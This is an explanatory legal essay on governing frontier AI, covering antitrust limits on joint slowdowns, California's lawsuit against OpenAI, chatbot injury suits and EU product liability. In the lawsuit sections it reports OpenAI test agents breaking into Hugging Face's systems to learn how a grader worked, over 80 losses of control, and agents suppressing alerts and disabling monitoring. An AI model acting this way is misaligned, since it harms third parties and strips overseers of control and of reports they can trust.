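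A promise by several developers to delay their next models looks much like an agreement to restrict output. If a court saw it that way, Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Safety might not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because competing on speed is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

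The law allows each company to slow down alone. Holland & Knight consider it much safer for rivals to invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable, and a federal statute on cooperative research gives such ventures partial protection. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, since the courts protect joint appeals to government. If Congress passed that law, the companies would slow down to comply with it and would not need an agreement among themselves.

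CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a proposed class action on 18 September, arguing that the companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and praising a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to each other, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the regular meetings the Accord provides for could also raise antitrust concerns.

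According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. No company wants to be the first to do so, so Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei says developers could slow down together without giving up their commercial position, which he presents as an advantage. A critic would object to this because Anthropic is currently ahead and a joint slowdown could keep it there.

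A slowdown can help Anthropic, which is a good reason to keep any antitrust waiver narrow, for instance by having officials in the room and barring talk of prices and customers. It is a weaker reason to refuse a waiver altogether, because the same slowdown can also make the public safer. Deciding what to permit may be harder. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. Until someone defines it, an agency could hardly tell whether an agreement slows dangerous work or merely competition.

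### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can act faster than legislatures. In the essay that proposed admitting evaluators, Anthropic promised to do so itself, and by November it had begun working with them. OpenAI had published its response to the July attack by late August. Developers also know their models better than anyone else, and in 2023 few legislators could have written a sensible threshold for biological risk.

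Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practices. This is his account of his own strategy, but it has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within a year. The policy also shows the limits of leading by example, because Anthropic later withdrew the part that would have burdened it most.

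Outside evaluators may also prove to be a weak check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the access that companies have given them but reports that it is less than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

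Amodei accepts much of this criticism. In his November essay he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of development and AI's role in building its successors. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. He still opposes a pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

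Voluntary standards can help bring about such laws by showing that a requirement is practical. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of the Accord's principles. But a voluntary agreement can also give politicians a reason to wait. Crowell & Moring also recall that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, and three years later Congress was still only considering a bill.

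California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework of the kind Anthropic pioneered and to follow it, with fines for breaches. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a warning that companies may submit one set of rules to the state and follow another.

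## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can sue an AI developer without the developer's consent or a new law on AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He relied on the state's rules on public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older than the technology. His allegations are unproven. *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, a Reuters report on the newsletter he sent out six days after filing, mentions no ruling.

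The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out the safeguards it puts on public products, and tested the models without proper oversight while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

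The state's account is harsher than the published record on one point. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, an alert on its own systems came first, though either way the company found out days late.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an activity or condition that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Examples include a blocked road and a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The state must prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing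 could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society.

However, a break-in at one company, Hugging Face, does not obviously injure the public, so the state describes a wider danger. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's press release announcing the suit, lists intrusions into code databases that many applications depend on, public information websites, and government databases holding health information. The state also fears attacks on power grids and hospitals, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Courts can act against a nuisance before its worst harm occurs, but the state will need evidence that the threat is real.

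American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to harm from a lawful product. OpenAI's case is closer to the factory fumes than to either of these because the harm came from the company's own operations, before any customer was involved, and that should help the state.

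### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that anybody believed a statement or lost money because of it. Fraud may be the easiest part of the case to prove, since OpenAI has admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the July tests. But Bonta's lawyers still have to find a public assurance specific enough to be false. A general remark that the company takes safety seriously would probably be too vague.

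If California wins on this ground, testing might not become any safer, because a company can stop deceiving people by promising less. Mengesha observes that companies gain from vague commitments, and a court that punishes a broken promise gives every developer another reason to be vague.

To show an unlawful practice, the state must show that the company broke some other law. The obvious candidates are laws against hacking, because the agents entered other people's systems, but these laws generally apply to someone who gains access knowingly or intentionally. No employee is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The state would have to argue that the company's knowledge of what its agents were likely to do is enough, or argue instead that the testing was unfair. Courts have no single definition of "unfair", though many weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

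### Why not negligence

Negligence is mainly a way for injured people to recover their losses, so it suits California's case less well than the accusation of carelessness might suggest. The injured party in July was Hugging Face, which lost a limited amount of data and the time its staff spent on the response. Even Hugging Face might struggle to recover that cost in negligence, because in 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles sue in negligence for purely financial losses. Florida did include negligence, along with strict liability, when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

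The two claims that Bonta chose avoid this problem. Both let the state act for the public and ask for changes in future conduct, and penalties for unfair competition do not depend on how much anyone lost. In California, a judge decides these claims without a jury. These features suit a case about a near miss, where the damage was small and the concern is future harm.

### OpenAI's answer

In statements to the press, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that every major laboratory has the same problem and said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), he said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state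 points to the intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

That objection is weaker in court than in public debate. American judges have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. That was a negligence case, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable could reason the same way. Pusateri's argument may even help the state, since OpenAI can hardly call the danger unforeseeable if every major developer had identified it before July. The argument is less damaging to OpenAI if they identified it only afterwards.

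OpenAI's improvements since July should help it more. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, so a company that has already fixed a fault can argue that no order is needed. In response, the state can cite OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The penalty

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. If a judge counted 80 incidents once each against the two defendants, the total would be

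80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. This figure projects current sales over a full year, and OpenAI did not confirm it. At that rate, the company takes in $400,000 about every three minutes. Even at $20 billion a year, it would take in the same amount in less than eleven minutes.

The total could be far higher, because the law does not define a violation and judges choose a unit that fits the case. In 1973 California's Supreme Court applied a companion law on false advertising to a firm accused of lying to sell encyclopedias. It counted one violation for each person lied to, however many lies that person heard. More recently, a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $1,250 for each misleading brochure or other message it had circulated about surgical mesh. An appeals court upheld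 about $302 million of that penalty in 2022.

The choice of unit therefore matters much more than the $2,500. In the last row of this table, the number of readers is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
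| A person who read a misleading assurance about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

These are upper limits. A judge sets the amount after considering factors such as how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and how much the defendant owns, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. Still, most of the possible penalty comes from the deception claim, because each reader of a deceptive statement can count as a separate violation, while the attack itself would cost OpenAI little.

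Counting by incident would also favour developers with poor monitoring, because OpenAI found and reported the 80 cases itself. IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's press release calls the attack on Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". To avoid punishing good monitoring, a judge could instead count misleading statements or days of unsafe testing, or reduce the penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly.

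### Profits, clean-up and court orders

The state also seeks disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. Until 2024, California courts could generally use this law only to make a company return money to the people it had taken it from. A new statute lets the attorney general seek ill-gotten gains even when they did not come from a particular victim. But the sum will be hard to work out. The research model behind most of the attack was not on sale, so it had earned nothing directly. The state could try to claim the money OpenAI saved by testing without proper monitoring, or part of the income from GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. The claim on Sol's income could be large, but the state would have to show how much of that income came from unsafe testing rather than from everything else that went into the model.

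Abatement, which means removing the nuisance, can be expensive. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The appeals court cut the number of homes covered, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. In OpenAI's case, a judge might order the company to secure its test systems or pay to repair systems that its agents damaged. Bonta complains in his press release that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A fund for such protection would make the company bear part of the externality, but it would extend the lead paint ruling well beyond the facts of that case.

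An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is the remedy most likely to change how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order California wants would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI now has rules of this kind, but it can rewrite them, which it could not do with a court order.

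The fine for breaking such an order is also small. The Unfair Competition Law sets it at up to $6,000 for each deliberate violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a full year of defiance would cost about $2.2 million. Other consequences would have to make the company comply. A judge can hold people in contempt, and few executives want to explain to investors why they are defying a court on safety. When security staff advised on 27 June that the run could continue, nobody had to ask whether it was legal. An injunction would give safety staff a strong argument when colleagues want to restart a test.

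### The defence that the AI acted alone

OpenAI wrote in August that its agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is probably true of what happened in July, but California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents OpenAI from using it as a defence. Under the law, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Air Canada lost a case in Canada after making a similar argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and so the airline was not responsible for the wrong fare information it gave a passenger. In Mondaq's view the defence was always doubtful, so AB 316 may have confirmed what most courts would have decided anyway.

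The law does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else shares the blame. OpenAI cannot argue that the agents are responsible and the company is not. But it can argue that the agents' autonomy made the harm hard to predict, and that no reasonable developer would have expected agents in a test to break into another company to learn how a grader worked.

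Much then depends on how specifically OpenAI had to foresee the attack. The state may well lose if OpenAI had to foresee agents attacking Hugging Face. If it had to foresee only that agents skilled at hacking might get out and enter other people's systems, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on 27 June is good evidence for the state. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the state.

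In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These claims can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Someone who lets a tiger out of its cage can foresee that it may bite somebody without knowing whom. The difficulty for the state is showing that the risk was as plain to OpenAI's staff in June as it looks now.

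Causation may be easier to prove. OpenAI has published an estimate that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of one attack, which could help the state's case, although an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. To obtain an order covering all of OpenAI's testing, the state would need to show that the same failings caused the other incidents, and it complains that it lacks the details.

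### What the case could bring to light

During the investigation that preceded the suit, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office. According to the complaint, as NPR describes it, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The number alone doesn't show how serious the cases were, and the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

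Before suing, Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it briefed the office several times, but this does not really contradict the complaint, because a company can give many briefings and still withhold the internal messages that would show why staff let the tests run.

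A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of getting them. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would go well beyond what Wijk and colleagues could examine, because they could not compel anyone to cooperate. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and employees questioned under oath have to answer.

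The public may not learn what the state finds out. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential during discovery, and OpenAI could fairly argue that a full description of how its agents escaped would help other attackers. Myrow adds that cases like this reveal information only if the parties do not settle before trial.

A settlement could still change OpenAI's conduct. In August 2026, Bonta and other attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over harm to children on social media. It includes default daily time limits and an independent auditor to oversee compliance. A similar agreement with OpenAI could impose monitoring rules and an outside inspector years before a final judgment, but it would probably remove the best chance of learning why the tests continued. A settlement may do more to improve OpenAI's own conduct, though other developers and lawmakers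 would learn more from a trial.

### Slow courts and technical orders

The lead paint case that local governments in California began in 2000 took nineteen years. Suits are often much quicker, and a judge can issue a preliminary injunction within months if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do harm. But Amodei wrote in September that a more dangerous group of agents could appear in 6 to 12 months. A final judgment against OpenAI would probably concern models the company had replaced long before.

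The judge would also have to write the order. An instruction to test models safely would be too vague to enforce. An order requiring the monitoring systems OpenAI uses today could be out of date before the appeal, especially as some agents have already learned to disable monitoring. A judge with no training in computer security would depend on experts hired by the two sides. An independent monitor with access to OpenAI's systems, like the auditor in the Meta settlement, would be a sensible solution. The judge could then set the aims and leave the monitor to set and revise the technical requirements.

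An injunction would bind only the defendants. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have, but neither company is a party to this suit. If an order slowed OpenAI's testing, its rivals could gain business, which would give OpenAI another reason to fight the order. Myrow suggests that a ruling could also warn those rivals that California is watching. Anthropic and Meta would have some reason to heed the warning, since Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and Meta's are nearby, but each company could argue that its own tests were different.

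In September, California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general also urged Congress to require federal oversight of safety testing and to have the government investigate serious incidents, with direct access to companies' books and records. Bonta wants any such law to let states enforce their own stricter rules. If the government had had such investigators in July, California would not have had to sue to find out what the 80 incidents were.

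## Product liability in the chatbot injury suits and in European law

California sued OpenAI on behalf of the public, while families who believe a chatbot harmed or killed a relative sue for their own losses. Many of these families rely on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries its defective products cause.

Under strict product liability, the families have to prove that the product had a defect, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. Unlike in a negligence claim, they do not have to prove that the company was careless.

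American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, and a warning defect if the maker failed to tell users about a danger that was not obvious. Copies of a program are normally identical, so suits over AI mostly concern design and warnings. But a woman who sued xAI over sexualised fake images of herself alleged all three, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

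In practice, strict liability for a design can come close to negligence. Courts in many American states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is much like asking whether the designers were careful. Courts in Florida and the European Union ask how much safety people are entitled to expect. That question is hard to answer for chatbots because the public has had only a few years to form expectations about them.

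### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. He became attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked and were working again.

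The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it continue. At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway decided what Garcia could try to prove, not whether anyone was liable.

The company argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example when parents blamed a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* books for a child's death. But in 2022 a Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product after a claimant blamed its design for distracting a driver. Conway followed that approach and held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the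 app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its chatbots imitate human habits such as stuttering. She could not base a product claim on the sexual conversations or the remarks about suicide themselves. Conway reasoned, though, that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's design.

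The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but his objection is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversation. Goldman also argued that the Constitution bars the government from requiring age checks online, but a month after the ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

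The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because speech expresses something and the defendants had not explained how "words strung together by an LLM" do so. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and that the only real question is who is speaking.

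A higher court might have resolved the dispute, but a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at this stage, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families, so no court has decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

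### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Other claims against the company remained. Kentucky alleged that the company's chatbots had led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued after one allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a business keeps running while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive cited legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, as Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports, so lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

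Character.ai's bankruptcy filing automatically halts private suits, and the company hopes to resolve all the claims against it together. At an auction, a new company called Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney offered $20 million for a technology licence (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), does not mention the people who say its chatbots injured them. It lists the court hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. State attorneys general who oppose the sales have asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

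A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of old claims, so injured people have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. That money normally goes first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. If the true figure is $100 million and creditors received all $44.7 million of the cash, they would recover about 45 cents on the dollar. They will probably get less because the bankruptcy costs come out first. It is unclear how far the estimate includes injury claims that no court has valued.

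Conway's ruling also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a defective component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and the computing power the app needed. This matters because Google can afford to pay almost any judgment. Garcia also alleged that Character Technologies was left "a shell of a company" by a $2.7 billion licensing deal in August 2024, under which Google rehired its founders. If so, most of the company's value was gone before the first family sued.

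### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in California that November. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the seven suits allege negligence and product defects and seek changes to the product, such as ending conversations about self-harm and alerting an emergency contact.

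The estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut then sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. She was not the user, but in many states, including Florida, strict liability also protects bystanders whom a defect could foreseeably injure. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The allegations are unproven.

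On 14 October 2026 eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They rely on consumer protection law and, like California, on public nuisance, so they mostly avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is a product.

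The states want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). A judge may doubt that misleading claims about a chatbot justify an order about research on future models.

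### The European directive

European legislators have settled by statute whether software is a product, a question Conway had to work out from older cases. *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and Council, treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it, which may happen soon, since developers update their models often.

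Some of the American difficulty remains in European law, because information does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice refused to hold a newspaper's publisher liable as a manufacturer after a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad advice to that column. The claimant would answer that the program that generated the advice is a product.

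Only individuals can claim, and they can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, from damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and from the destruction of data they do not use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. A claimant must claim within three years of learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and normally within ten years of the product's release, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

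A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. A company cannot make a dangerous product acceptable simply by listing its dangers.

The claimant still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but two rules make this easier. A claimant whose case is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

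| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
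| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row could matter most for AI, because the claimant does not have to explain how the model works internally. Garcia could not rely on such a rule. Under it, she would have had to show that the app's design was a likely cause of her son's death, and the company would then have had to prove otherwise.

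A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. It must also keep up with new research for as long as it controls the product, for instance through updates. Member states may restrict this defence under strict conditions, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes.

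AI developers may find the defence attractive because nobody fully understands why their models behave as they do, so a developer could argue that no known test would have revealed a particular failure. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with this principle. If they accept the defence whenever a model behaves unexpectedly, the directive will do little about the failures that are hardest to foresee.

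Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June only Hungary had done so, while ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a state is late, an injured person normally cannot rely on the directive in a claim against a company. They have to hope that judges can interpret existing national law to match the directive, or sue the state for its delay.

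### Laws that did not pass

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those brought by companies and those against businesses that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did.

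In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year, when European governments were worried about over-regulation and the United States was deregulating, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) by the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates. Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring system, or a company whose records an AI agent destroys, therefore has to rely on national law, which differs between 27 countries and often offers no special help with proof.

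In the United States, senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI developers nationwide and let individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general sue in federal court. It was still a proposal when Barnes & Thornburg described it in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A draft is an earlier stage than a bill, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software as a product, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

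### Whether the suits changed the products

Both companies have made their chatbots safer for young people since families began to sue, but the timeline is not a simple one of lawsuits followed by safety changes.

| Change | Date | Relation to the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI stops rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds | By August 2024 | About two months before Garcia sued |
| Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline | October 2024 | The week Garcia sued |
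| ChatGPT begins to remind users to take breaks | August 2025 | About three weeks before the Raines sued |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | A month after the Raines sued |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | November 2025 | A year after Garcia sued, six months after Conway's ruling |

Two of these changes came before the suit that might seem to explain them. OpenAI could still have introduced break reminders in response to Garcia's case, but nothing published shows this. When Character.AI announced its ban for under-18s, it cited press reports and questions from regulators. A company has reasons not to admit that a lawsuit made it change a product, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

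The lawsuits probably contributed, since they produced much of the press coverage and political attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety. But their effect on developers' decisions remains unproven, and the cases that settled will not go to trial, where internal messages might have shown it.

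### Harm that product liability misses

Causation would have been hard to prove at a trial. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A jury would have had to decide how much the chatbot contributed. The presumptions in the European directive make causation easier for claimants to prove, but a company can still rebut them with evidence of other causes.

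Many products also combine one company's model with another's app and a third company's changes. The European directive lets an injured person claim from the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. This helps when one of the companies is bankrupt, but the claimant still has to find out which part failed. Goldman fears that developers will stop letting others use their models if they are liable for whatever others build with them, which would leave the market to a few large companies.

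Product liability works through individual injuries, so it does little about harm that is spread thinly across many people. The eight states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT undermines critical thinking, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Even if that is true, hardly anyone could prove a personal loss large enough to sue over.

The attack on Hugging Face falls outside the European directive partly because the victim was a company. In addition, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market, and the rest ran on a commercial model in an internal test. The directive does not apply to a model until a company sells it or puts it into commercial service, however dangerous the tests may be.

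## The proposal for strict liability with punitive damages

American judges often explain reasonable care with a rule from a case about a barge, which broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank while the man who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the case of the tugboats without radios, wrote in 1947 that care is due when its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In symbols, a person has to take a precaution when

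*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, only that part counts.

In a negligence case, a court can use this rule to decide whether the defendant was careless. Under strict liability the court doesn't need the rule, but a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to apply the rule to its own conduct. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, counts this among the main advantages of strict liability.

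### A developer that cannot pay

This reasoning assumes that the developer has the money. Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion, and that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. Society's expected loss is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion a year.

The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year.

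A precaution that removed the danger for $3 billion a year would be well worth the money to society, but the developer would decline it because that would mean spending $3 billion to save $1 billion.

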